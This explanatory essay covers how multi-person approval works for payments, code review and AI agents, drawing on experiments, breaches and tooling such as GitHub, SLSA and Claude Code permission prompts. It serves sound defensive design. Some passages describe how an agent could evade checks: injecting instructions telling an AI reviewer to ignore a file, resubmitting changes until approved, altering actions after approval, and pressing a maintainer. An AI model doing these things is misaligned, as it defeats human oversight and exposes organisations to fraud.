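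The partner who rolled second resembles a checker, because that player saw the first report and decided whether the pair got paid. Half of these players reported a match in all 20 rounds. Whenever the first player reported a six in every round, the second player always matched it. But when the second player earned a flat one euro per round, reported matches fell to about 41%. They fell by a similar amount when the first player earned the flat wage instead. A company shouldn't reward an approver for the volume of sales or payments they approve, and these results suggest that it should worry about the requester's bonus too.

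In most of these games, the partners could not cheat each other, though real accomplices can. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) added that possibility. Participants in fixed groups of six could cheat the experimenter together, but each also had a reason to betray their partner. Collusion held up when everyone could see all group members' previous reports. With less information, partners often betrayed one another. People who had been dishonest when acting alone were also less trustworthy accomplices.

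This suggests that accomplices are easier to find in a small, stable team whose members know each other's history. Collusion is common in detected fraud. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 51.4% of frauds inside organisations involved more than one person, and a 2016 analysis of 750 fraudsters, 62% of whom had colluded. Two-person controls may explain part of this, since a fraudster who needs a second approval has to recruit someone or give up, and those who give up don't appear in the surveys.

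### When a second approver does help

A second approver adds most when they check something different. Suppose one approver examines an invoice and misses 5% of frauds. If an equally skilled colleague examines the same invoice and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the pair misses 1.7%. Someone who telephones the supplier instead of examining the invoice could miss a third of all frauds and still reduce the total as much, if their misses are unrelated to the first approver's. A company with a limited budget may therefore gain more by adding a simple check of a different kind than by adding a second expert. At Citibank, such a check would have been to compare the total payment with the interest due.

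If both approvers must look at the same evidence, each should record a decision before learning the other's. Discussing the request afterwards can still help, because one approver may have noticed something the other missed. But an approver who refused should switch to approval only because of new evidence about the request, such as a confirmed bank account, and the log should keep the original refusal and the reason for the change. In Schikora's experiment, participants received no new facts about the harm to outsiders between their first and last choices.

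Approvers also need to know that someone will judge their work individually. Companies can occasionally insert test requests that should be rejected and tell each approver how many they caught. The same tests would show how far two approvers' errors overlap, but it would take many of them. If each approver lets through 5% of bad requests, 200 tests would produce an average of 0.5 joint failures if their errors were unrelated and about 3.4 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. One joint failure would be weak evidence of overlap, but four or five would be good evidence that the two approvers tend to miss the same requests.

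The benefit also depends on who the second approver is. The 2026 simulation found a clear benefit only among experienced nurses, so having a junior employee countersign for a senior one may add little. The second approver should be skilled enough to do the whole check alone and should not report to the requester or the first approver. Drawing the pair at random for each request makes collusion harder, and fixed pay removes one reason for it.

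Finally, a second approver needs enough time to check each action, so a company can't require one for everything. Someone who typically approves a payment in four seconds is signing it without really checking it. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving independent checks for higher-risk medicines and providing the staff to do them properly. For an AI agent that makes hundreds of payments a day, a company could require two people to approve new suppliers, changed bank details and large sums, and let one person approve the rest.

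## What approvers are shown and what is hidden from them

When approvers judge a request, they may see a colleague's vote, the requester's name and a summary of the action. Seeing the vote can lead them to copy it, and seeing the name can lead them to defer to the requester. Blinding hides such information to prevent these errors, but it may also hide useful evidence.

### Hiding approvers' votes from each other

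Suppose two approvers must both agree before an AI agent pays an $80,000 invoice. Alone, each would approve 5% of bad requests and refuse 5% of good ones, and their errors are unrelated. If the second approver sees the first one's yes and copies it one time in five, the pair approves 1.2% of bad requests instead of 0.25%. Hiding the first vote until the second is cast prevents this copying. It also raises wrong refusals from 8.8% to 9.75% of good requests, because copying sometimes led the second approver to accept a good request they would otherwise have refused.

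An approver can work out another approver's vote even when the system hides it. If the system forwards a request to the second approver only after the first has approved it, the second approver knows how the first voted. A message such as "1 of 2 approvals received" also reveals the vote. To keep votes secret, the system has to send the request to both people at once and show no running total. Doing so takes a second person's time even on requests that the first refuses, but these are few if most requests are good.

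Hiding approvers' votes and reasons from one another also hides useful findings, such as that a supplier's telephone number is disconnected. The system can release the votes and reasons once everybody has answered, and let anyone who approved change their mind before the payment goes out. Approvers who know that colleagues will see their answers also have a reason to be careful.

Hiding refusals from an earlier attempt would help a requester who is shopping for approval. But an approver who sees an earlier refusal first may simply repeat it, and the record would then show two refusals when only one person had judged the request. The system can ask the approver for a provisional answer, then show the earlier refusals before the final decision.

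### Second readings of mammograms

Breast screening provides evidence on hiding one reviewer's vote from the next. Two specialists, called readers, examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied about 1.12 million women screened at 43 English centres. For 34% of the women, the screening software hid the first reader's opinion from the second by displaying only the word "Entered". If the readers disagreed, a third reader or a group made the decision.

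When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. Seeing the decision appeared to remove about one disagreement in six. When the first reader did not recall the woman, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way.

If the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the case can bypass the tie-breaker, who might have recognised a false alarm. Some centres, however, also reviewed recalls on which both readers agreed. Centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 4.16% when they could. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer in the first group and 20.6% in the second. Screening found cancer in about the same share of all women in both groups. A company that calls in a third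 approver only when the first two disagree would have the same problem if the second approver could see the first one's vote.

The English data can't prove that blinding caused the difference. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), so the centres probably differed in other ways. But the six centres that used both methods showed a similar drop in recalls, which makes the result more credible.

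Blinding had a different effect in a Dutch programme where either reader could recall a woman and the readers alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading. Cooper and colleagues report that blinded pairs caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for unblinded pairs, but also raised false alarms for 2.6% of women, up from 2.2%. The rule for handling disagreements therefore affects which error blinding reduces. When two approvers must both agree to a payment, either can stop it, just as either Dutch reader could trigger a recall, so blinding them should stop more fraud but also block more legitimate invoices.

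Even an independent second opinion can add false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens, in which the first readers found 616 cancers. The blinded second readers found another 82 but also raised 530 more false alarms.

### Hiding the requester from the approver

An approver who knows who is asking may be too harsh or too trusting. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that Google engineers got more or less pushback from code reviewers depending on the engineers' gender, race or ethnicity, and age. They estimated that the company lost more than 1,000 hours of engineers' time a day as a result. Too much trust leads to wrong approvals. Hiding the requester's name reduces this risk, because a fraudster who takes over a director's account then gains less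 from the director's authority.

But the requester's identity can help the approver judge a request. A request to pay a new supplier is more suspicious from an agent that normally only books travel. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person who delegated the authority for it. The approval system can check that authority and log the name, while showing the approver only the relevant facts, such as "this agent has never paid a supplier before".

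### Google's experiment with anonymous authors

In early 2019, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues at Google tested whether hiding the requester works in practice. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, they gave engineers a browser extension that removed the author's name from code they were reviewing. They randomly assigned a third of the volunteers to a control group that could see the names. 300 engineers reported on 5,217 reviews with hidden names, and 95 reported on 1,935 with visible names. After approving a change, each engineer in the hidden-name group tried to name its author.

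| Type of review | Named the author correctly | Unsure | Guessed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review, usually by someone on the author's team | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| Review of coding style and practices, by a randomly assigned reviewer | 5% | 95% | Under 1% |

Reviewers most often recognised authors by the part of the code or the kind of change. The next most common reason was that the two had communicated, usually because the author had contacted the reviewer. A small finance team would probably recognise a colleague's invoices in the same way. Hiding the name works much better when the system draws approvers at random from a large pool.

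Hiding names did not significantly change the time engineers spent on each review. Both groups slowed down during the experiment, perhaps because they knew researchers were studying them. Even so, 36% of the engineers who had reviewed without names thought afterward that it had slowed them down, and 55% expected it to do so if Google adopted it permanently.

Hiding authors' names did not appear to reduce quality either. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted how many approved changes Google later had to undo, and found no significant difference between changes approved with names hidden and those the same engineers approved just before or after. When asked about the main benefit of hiding names, a third of the engineers who answered said they reviewed more thoroughly because they could not rely on the author's expertise. Slightly more than a third saw no benefit or weren't sure there was one.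 One engineer admitted being more willing to approve a trusted colleague's work even without fully understanding it.

These results don't show that anonymity makes decisions fairer or helps reviewers catch more bad code. The researchers didn't measure bias directly, and code that nobody had to undo may still contain mistakes. The volunteers also used the system for only about two weeks, and regularly asking them to guess the author kept them thinking about who it was.

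Reviewers could press a button to reveal the author but did so in fewer than 1% of reviews. In one case, the extension hid the name of a person being added to the list of people who control a piece of code, and the reviewer needed to know who would get the access. For this kind of request, the person's name is part of the action and the system should show it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend keeping the button, showing the author's time zone, and revealing the name after approval. An approval system could also log each use of the button, so that approvers don't press it out of habit.

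### Hiding the approver from the requester

Keeping approvers anonymous makes it harder to bribe, threaten or avoid a particular one, and it protects a junior approver who refuses a director's request. The Google experiment didn't test this kind of anonymity, because authors could see who was reviewing their code.

An anonymous approver would miss conversations with the author outside the review tool. When engineers explained why such conversations had taken place, 31% of the explanations concerned introducing the change, requesting a review or asking for a faster one. Another 27% concerned discussing the change or clarifying a comment, and 15% concerned questions. Some of these conversations help the reviewer understand the work, but a persistent requester can also use them to apply pressure.

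Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest anonymous messaging and storing the messages alongside the code. In an approval system, an approver could then ask for a supplier's contract anonymously, and an auditor could later see whether the requester had applied pressure. The requester should be told why a request was refused and be able to appeal. The log should still name the approver so that someone is accountable for the decision.

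Approvers' anonymity is weak when there are few of them. If only three people can approve payments and two are on holiday, an AI agent that can read the office calendar can identify who will decide.

### When every approver sees the same false display

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed approval from at least three authorised people, known as signers. The signers reviewed and approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025).

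The attackers had altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions, a page belonging to an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. The security firm Sygnia had found no break-in to Bybit's own systems when it reported on the theft, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Even if all the signers were honest and the approval rule worked as designed, three approvals gave little more protection than one because all three people relied on the same page.

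Something similar may have happened at the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024, when thieves took about $230 million. Its wallet needed four signatures, three from WazirX and one from another company. Investigators found no evidence that attackers had compromised the three devices WazirX's signers used, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea. Outside researchers suspect that the signers approved a different transaction from the one they intended. A second organisation adds little protection to a quorum if its approver relies on the same false information.

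The table shows how a shared display limits the value of a quorum. When the display is accurate, each approver independently misses 5% of bad requests. In the last column, the display is false for one bad request in 100, and every approver who sees it is misled.

| Approvers who must all agree | Bad requests approved with an accurate display | Bad requests approved with a display that is sometimes false |
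|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | Almost none | 1.00% |

If a shared display is false one time in 100, the company cannot reduce the error rate below 1% by adding approvers, because they all fail whenever the display is false. Two approvers with separate displays would have an error rate of only 0.35% if each display is false one time in 100 and the two fail independently, which is lower than the rate for five approvers who share a display. An attacker who controls a shared display can make it false every time, as happened at Bybit, and then the number of approvers hardly matters.

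### Summaries and readable details

An AI-written summary can mislead every approver on a panel in the same way. Suppose an agent describes the $80,000 payment as "monthly invoice from a regular supplier" and leaves out that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday. Every approver who relies on the summary will miss the most important warning sign. The omission needn't be deliberate, since the agent may also have treated the forged invoice as genuine.

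The approval system should take the amount, payee and bank account from the payment instruction, and the date the bank account was last changed from its own records. Approvers can then read the agent's summary, treating it as the requester's argument for the payment. A second summary from a different AI model would add little, because both models may have read the same forged invoice.

Approvers can use the real details only if they understand them. According to Rivas and colleagues, the approval request on a Bybit signer's own device would probably have contained technical data that was hard to tell apart from that of a normal transaction. They found that the wallet could do far more than Bybit needed, and argue that a simpler one could have described each transfer in plain terms. They also suggest automatically checking each transaction against fixed rules. An AI agent's tool that can only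 pay suppliers is easier to supervise than one that can run any command on the company's accounts, because the system can show each payment in one line.

### Tying approval to an exact action

Even an accurate display gives no protection if the action can change after approval. An agent could collect two approvals for a payment to a known supplier and then send the money to another account. To prevent this, each approver can sign the exact details, and the payment software can refuse to carry out anything else.

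*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) describes a way to do this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. One company proposed it, and it has not been adopted as a standard.

Suppose a company uses it to require approval from two of three listed people for the $80,000 payment. The system converts the exact payment details into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit. Each approver then signs separately, using a device that holds a secret key and confirms that its user is present. The signature covers the hash, the approver's identity, the stated time of signing and the version of the approval rules. Before sending the money, the payment software checks everything itself, even if another program has already done so.

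| What the software checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| Each signature matches the exact action | Changing the amount or bank account after approval |
| Each signature refers to the current rules | Lowering the quorum after collecting a signature |
| Each approver is on the list for this action | Approval by an employee with no authority over it |
| The approvers are different people, and none is the requester | Voting twice or approving one's own request |
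| Each signature comes from a different key | Using one device under two names |
| The signatures fall within a time limit, 15 minutes by default | Completing an old, half-approved request much later |

If any check fails or any information is missing, the payment doesn't go ahead. A completed set of approvals works only once, so the agent can't use it to pay the same invoice twice. The software must get the rules and the list of approvers from a source it already trusts. Otherwise, an attacker could supply false rules that require only one approval.

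The design also records signed refusals, which nobody can later turn into approvals. Schrock lets the organisation decide how much weight to give one refusal when enough other people approve. The company would still need to link repeated requests for the same payment, so that the agent can't get around a refusal by asking again.

### Choosing what to sign and when approval expires

The hash protects only the details it covers. If it includes the amount but leaves out the bank account, someone can redirect the payment without invalidating the approval. If an agent asks to run a program, the hash must cover the program's contents as well as its name, or the agent could replace the file after approval. Code-review tools can similarly cancel approvals when an author adds changes.

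Some details change for innocent reasons after approval. A flight that cost $847 when the traveller approved it may cost $851 a minute later, and an approval for the exact price would no longer be valid. The traveller could instead approve that flight at any price up to $860. This avoids a second request, but it lets the agent pay up to $13 more than the fare the traveller saw. A limit is reasonable for a ticket's price, but the payee's bank account should match the approved one exactly.

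A time limit also stops some legitimate requests. If two approvers each sign at a random moment in an eight-hour day, they will sign within 15 minutes of each other only about 6% of the time, so the company would have to arrange for them to sign together. They could still review the payment beforehand, because the 15 minutes start with the first signature. A longer limit is more convenient but gives an attacker more time to take over a second approver's device after the first has signed.

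The stated signing times don't prove when people signed, because someone could backdate them. Schrock therefore requires the software to check separately, against a trusted clock, that the approvals haven't expired.

### What signatures cannot prove

Bybit's signers signed the exact transaction that the attackers carried out, but their screens showed a different one, so signing the exact details would not by itself have protected Bybit. EP-QUORUM has the same limitation, because a person can't read a hash and has to trust the program that displays the payment. Schrock acknowledges that the signatures don't prove what appeared on the screen or whether the approver understood it. Rivas and colleagues recommend devices that show the details in readable form before the person signs, which can help even when an attacker controls the signer's laptop.

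A dishonest program could also show each approver something different. For high-value requests that people approve in a fixed order, Schrock recommends showing each approver the earlier decisions. This would help approvers spot inconsistencies but also encourage the copying that Cooper and colleagues found among mammogram readers. A company can get most of the benefit by comparing what the program showed each person while hiding their votes until everyone has voted.

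The order of approvals is hard to prove. In July 2026, Schrock presented a method in which each signature referred to the details of the previous approval. In the September version, Schrock withdrew the claim that this proved the order, because someone could prepare all the details in advance, collect the signatures in reverse and then present them in the right order. In the new method, each signature depends on the previous approver's completed signature, but this still doesn't prove that the later approver looked at the earlier decision.

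Two different keys can still belong to one person. Someone who registers two devices under two false identities can pass every check in the table, so the company has to verify who people are before adding them to the list. Two real approvers can also collude, although their signatures will identify them afterwards.

Schrock also recommends recording when each approver first opened a request and when they signed it. An approver who signs off on an $80,000 invoice three seconds after opening it probably didn't read it, and the company could require another review before paying. But these times come from the same system that shows the request, so an attacker who controls the display may be able to falsify them too.

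## Approval rules in code review

Anyone who can change the software behind an approval system can weaken it. If a company's payment program requires human approval above $10,000, an engineer who raises that limit to $100,000 lets the AI agent pay an $80,000 invoice without approval. Most software companies control such edits through code review, in which someone other than the author examines a change before it is added to the shared code. Review tools log every request and vote, so researchers can measure how approval rules work in practice.

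### How a change gets approved

On GitHub, an engineer edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and saves the edits as commits. The engineer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Automated tests run, and reviewers see what the change adds and removes. Each reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and the engineer may revise the code several times. Once the pull request meets the project's rules, someone merges it.

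GitHub doesn't require approval until an administrator protects the main branch. *About protected branches* describes the settings, most of which GitHub leaves to the administrator.

The administrator first chooses how many people with write access, meaning permission to edit the code, must approve a change. If 200 engineers have write access and the project requires one approval, any of the other 199 can approve an engineer's change. A code-owner rule narrows the choice by requiring approval from the designated owner of the code being changed. The company could make its payments security team the owner of the file that contains the $10,000 limit.

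A project also has to choose whether approvals still count after the code changes. An author could get approval for a harmless edit and then add the higher payment limit. GitHub can cancel existing approvals whenever the proposed change differs from what the reviewers saw. A milder setting keeps the old approvals but requires the latest version to be approved by someone other than the person who last edited the code. Under this setting, if the project requires two approvals and the author adds a line after getting both, one fresh approval is enough, so the line can go in after only one reviewer has seen it. GitHub recommends cancelling old approvals if a company is worried about people slipping in unapproved code.

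GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, but a reviewer could add lines to a colleague's pull request and then approve all of it. The milder setting prevents this by requiring someone else to approve the reviewer's lines.

If an administrator on GitHub requests changes, the pull request can't merge until that person approves it. But when the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, unless the project restricts who may do so. GitHub also prevents one simple kind of approver shopping, because an objection to one open pull request blocks any other that ends in the same commit. A requester could presumably get around this by closing the first request or changing a single character.

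By default, administrators can bypass all these protections, though a project can apply the rules to administrators too. Companies want an override for emergencies, such as an outage at 3 a.m. when no reviewer is awake. They can limit the risk by giving it to a few on-call engineers, alerting the team each time someone uses it, and reviewing the change the next working day. This compromise is reasonable for code that the company can quickly undo, but not for a change that could send money abroad within minutes.

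### The two-person rule in SLSA

SLSA is a security framework that helps organisations show how they produced their software. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels of control over source code. Level 4, the highest, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. A trusted person must be a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers if the author is not a trusted person.

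Both people must agree to the final version, so later edits need review too. Approval also covers only one place, such as one branch of one project. Someone who copies approved code elsewhere generally needs a new review, because code that is safe in a test program may be dangerous in a payment system.

SLSA lets organisations exempt trusted robots, such as a program that routinely updates outside components, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. It has no similar exemption for people who are short of time. An organisation that switches off a control and merges changes without it must restart its record of continuous enforcement from a later version.

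A two-person rule also needs two trustworthy people. XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, depended for years on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, who had written publicly about his limited time and poor mental health. Unfamiliar accounts complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control, much as the AI agent in the UK test later pressed a maintainer to approve its code. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan spent more than two years building trust, became a co-maintainer and released versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating unusually slow logins. Requiring two maintainers to approve each release would have given Collin a veto, but he was overworked and trusted the only other approver, who was the attacker.

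### Whether more reviewers find more defects

The most direct experiment on the number of reviewers is Porter, Siy and colleagues' *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), which studied a team building a compiler at the telephone equipment maker Lucent. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers, in addition to the author, to inspect each piece of new code. Some pieces went to two separate teams of reviewers. The reviewers were professional developers drawn at random, usually from a pool of 11. Each read the code alone before meeting the others to agree on a list of defects. The team completed 88 inspections in 18 months.

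When a single team inspected the code, two reviewers found more defects than one, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. The larger teams used much more staff time. Two reviewers who inspected the code in separate sessions found about as many defects as two who met.

The lack of improvement from two reviewers to four is surprising. If each reviewer found 30% of the defects and their misses were unrelated, two would find 51% and four would find 76%. Porter and colleagues found that members of four-person teams each found as many defects on their own as members of pairs did, and teammates rarely found the same ones. But at the meetings, teams of four dismissed a larger share of their members' reports, possibly including real defects. If that explains the result, the gain levelled off partly because reviewers talked each other out of valid objections. A system that records each reviewer's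 objection separately might keep more of the benefit.

The experiment was small, and the comparison rests on 7 inspections by one reviewer, 26 by two and 13 by four. The researchers stopped using single reviewers early because those reviewers found too few defects. An analysis of all the arrangements together showed no significant effect on the number of defects found. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the researchers couldn't measure what share the reviewers missed.

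Later studies rely mostly on project records, which are harder to interpret. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes research in which 54–56% of reviews missed bugs, and reviews with few reviewers were more likely to miss problems. But Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, found little support for a direct link between code review and defects found after release. They re-examined data from Qt, a toolkit for building apps, and repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser. Statistical models that ignored code review explained these defects at least as well as models that included it.

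This doesn't prove that review is useless. The parts of the software with more reviewers also tended to have more past defects, perhaps because teams take extra care with code that has caused trouble before. A simple comparison can therefore make extra reviewers look harmful, just as hospitals with the best surgeons may have high death rates because they treat the sickest patients. Random assignment, as at Lucent, avoids this problem.

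The Lucent result supports having two reviewers besides the author, whereas SLSA's rule requires only one. Many projects have settled on two without a formal requirement. In the early 2010s, a typical change in several large Microsoft and Google projects had two active reviewers.

These studies are mostly about honest mistakes. Security flaws can be harder to see, and an attacker will try to hide them. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. The developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a company can't just choose the reviewers who raise the most objections.

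### Asking a team or a named person

At Meta, a change can go ahead after one reviewer accepts it. Authors often send their changes to a whole team, and each member may assume that someone else will respond. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy on 12,500 authors, split evenly into two groups. When authors in one group asked only a team for review, the system also assigned an individual reviewer, chosen at random from the three it rated most suitable. In the other group, such requests went only to the team.

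Naming a specific reviewer cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6%. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so there was no sign that they rushed. One engineer worried that these assignments would delay other work, but changes that already had a named reviewer did not take significantly longer. Meta then adopted the system for every change sent only to a team.

Rigby and colleagues attribute the delay under team assignment to the bystander effect, a case of the diffusion of responsibility described earlier. But the system had also rated the named reviewers as knowledgeable, so some of the improvement may have come from assigning reviews to better-suited people. The experiment measured speed and doesn't show whether reviews assigned to a team missed more defects.

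Meta's system was most influenced by how much time a candidate had recently spent looking at the same author's code. That helps to find someone who understands the work, but the system wasn't designed to find the most independent reviewer, and it may favour close colleagues, who are more likely to trust the author. When another Meta experiment moved less busy reviewers up the list, authors chose the top suggestion for about 20% of changes instead of 30%, apparently because they preferred someone more experienced. Requesters who can choose their approver act on their own preferences, even when they have no bad intentions.

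A study of the Firefox browser suggests that asking a team to review a change, rather than named individuals, may improve quality. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,318 changes. About a third went only to a group at first, and 63% went only to named individuals. Changes sent to groups were less likely to cause regressions (faults in features that had previously worked). Approval took about as long either way. Developers also said that group requests spread the work more evenly and helped train new reviewers.

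Firefox's automatic rules often assign review requests to a group based on which files a change touches, so group-reviewed code may differ from other code in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. Perhaps the group also lets the best-qualified person take the review, whereas an author choosing an individual may pick a friend or whoever answers fastest.

The Meta and Firefox results are compatible, because a company can keep the whole team informed and still make one person responsible for answering, as Meta's experiment did. For a dangerous change, the company should also stop other team members from approving it in that person's place, so that the author can't simply ask the most lenient reviewer.

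### Who counts when AI writes the code

Suppose an engineer asks Copilot, GitHub's AI coding agent, to make the payment program faster. Copilot writes the code, opens a pull request and asks the engineer to review it. Even if the engineer reads every line and approves, GitHub doesn't treat them as an independent reviewer. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the engineer's approval doesn't count towards the required number, and someone else must approve. GitHub specified in guidance from spring 2026 that this rule applies to whoever asked Copilot to create the pull request.

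There is a case for counting the engineer who requested the code as an approver. People overlook mistakes in code they wrote because they remember what they meant to write, and this engineer didn't write it. But the engineer may have defined the task badly. For example, an engineer who forgets that suppliers' bank details can change might ask the agent to store them to save time. The agent may build exactly what the engineer asked for, and neither would find the mistake. A colleague who had no part in the request is more likely to ask what happens when a supplier changes banks.

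The stronger reason not to count the requester's approval is to prevent misuse. If it counted, a dishonest engineer could tell the agent to raise the payment limit, then approve and merge the change alone. The two-person rule would apply only to engineers who write the code themselves.

Stripe does the opposite for payments, counting the agent and the administrator as two parties. That makes sense if the purpose is to control the agent and the company already trusts the administrator to send money alone. Code review usually has to protect the company from its employees as well, so an employee and the agent they direct should count as one party.

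SLSA's definitions lead to the same conclusion. An agent isn't a human, so it can't be one of the two trusted persons, which leaves only the engineer. The table shows how many people a company can be sure wrote or reviewed the code in several situations, assuming human reviewers read what they approve.

| Who produces the change | Who approves it | Does the approval count on GitHub? | People known to have written or reviewed the code |
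|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer, by hand | A colleague | Yes | Two |
| An engineer, who submits AI-written code under their own name | A colleague | Yes | One |
| Copilot, at an engineer's request | The same engineer | No | One |
| Copilot, at an engineer's request | A colleague | Yes | One |
| An engineer, by hand | Copilot | Only if administrators allow it | One |

In the second and fourth rows, the engineer may have read the code carefully or not at all. Before AI, writing a change at least forced the author to think about it. Now a project that requires one approval can merge code that only one person has read, even though the record shows that two people were involved. To be sure two people have read an AI-written change, the company could require two approvals from people who didn't request it, or one such approval plus a signed statement from the engineer that they have read it.

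The second row is also the hardest to enforce. GitHub can recognise a pull request that its own agent opened, but an engineer can generate code with another tool and submit it as their own. A company that applies stricter rules only to code disclosed as AI-written gives engineers a reason to hide the AI's role. It is safer to set the number of approvals according to what the code can do.

### When AI is also the reviewer

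Copilot can review code as well as write it. According to GitHub, its reviews are comments by default and don't count as approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they would a person's.

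If a project requires one approval and accepts Copilot's, an engineer can merge a change that no other person has seen. That may be fine for correcting a spelling mistake on a help page, but it wouldn't satisfy SLSA's two-person rule. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can also automatically review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. A company that accepts Copilot's approvals should test whether they count on those pull requests. If they do, code could reach the main version without any person reading it, and the writer and reviewer might share blind spots.

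The author of a pull request can also influence the reviewer. Projects can give Copilot written instructions about what to check, which it reads from the branch under review. GitHub says this lets people test new instructions before merging them. However, a hostile author, or an agent trying to get its code accepted, could submit a dangerous file and add an instruction to ignore it in the same pull request. The company can reduce this risk by not letting Copilot approve changes to its instruction files and requiring a human owner to approve them.

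An AI reviewer is also easier to ask repeatedly. Copilot usually reviews a change in less than 30 seconds, so an agent could revise and resubmit a bad change 100 times in an hour. If the reviewer had a 1% chance of wrongly approving each version, and its decisions were independent, the agent would have a 63% chance of getting at least one version approved. Real decisions would be less independent, but the company should still limit the number of attempts and send the change to a person once the agent reaches the limit.

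In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), three AI reviewers caught more of the important bugs than one did, but raised more false alarms. Performance improved substantially when another step checked the reviewers' comments before passing them on.

Finding defects is only one purpose of approval in code review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents now supersede human inspection. It cites research at Microsoft that concluded reviews rarely catch deep logic errors and are more useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. If AI finds more defects at lower cost, companies have good reason to let it do most of the searching. But a company may still want a second person to agree before anyone raises the limit on unapproved payments, even if the code change contains no errors.

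### Amazon's reported rules in 2026

In March 2026, some press accounts said Amazon had begun requiring two-person review for changes to about 335 critical retail systems. Separate reports said senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI.

The denial doesn't necessarily contradict the first account, because a rule about critical systems applies whether or not an engineer used AI. Such a rule would also be easier to enforce than one about AI-assisted code. A company knows which system a change affects and can require extra review automatically, but it often can't tell whether AI helped write the code, especially when engineers use AI for nearly everything.

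Senior sign-off would also be hard to sustain. If six engineers each produce five AI-assisted changes a day and one senior engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing each, the reviews would take seven and a half hours a day. The senior engineer would soon have to delay the work or approve it without reading it properly.

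## How well people check the actions of AI agents

Most of the calculations so far assumed that an approver stops 95% of bad requests. In experiments, people checking the actions of AI agents have done far worse.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of those prompts with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew researchers were evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed,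 so approving it did no damage.

Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown. An automated check, in which an AI model decides whether each action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Fatigue may not explain the testers' whole decline, because those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start.

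The testers' own files were not at risk, so people working on real projects might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures when it announced that its automated check, auto mode, would replace permission prompts as the default for most subscribers, which lets its product work longer without interruption. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant prompts. But he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting attacks.

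### Approval fatigue

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users are clearly willing to say no, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. But after hundreds of harmless prompts, people tend to approve the next one without reading it, a habit known as approval fatigue.

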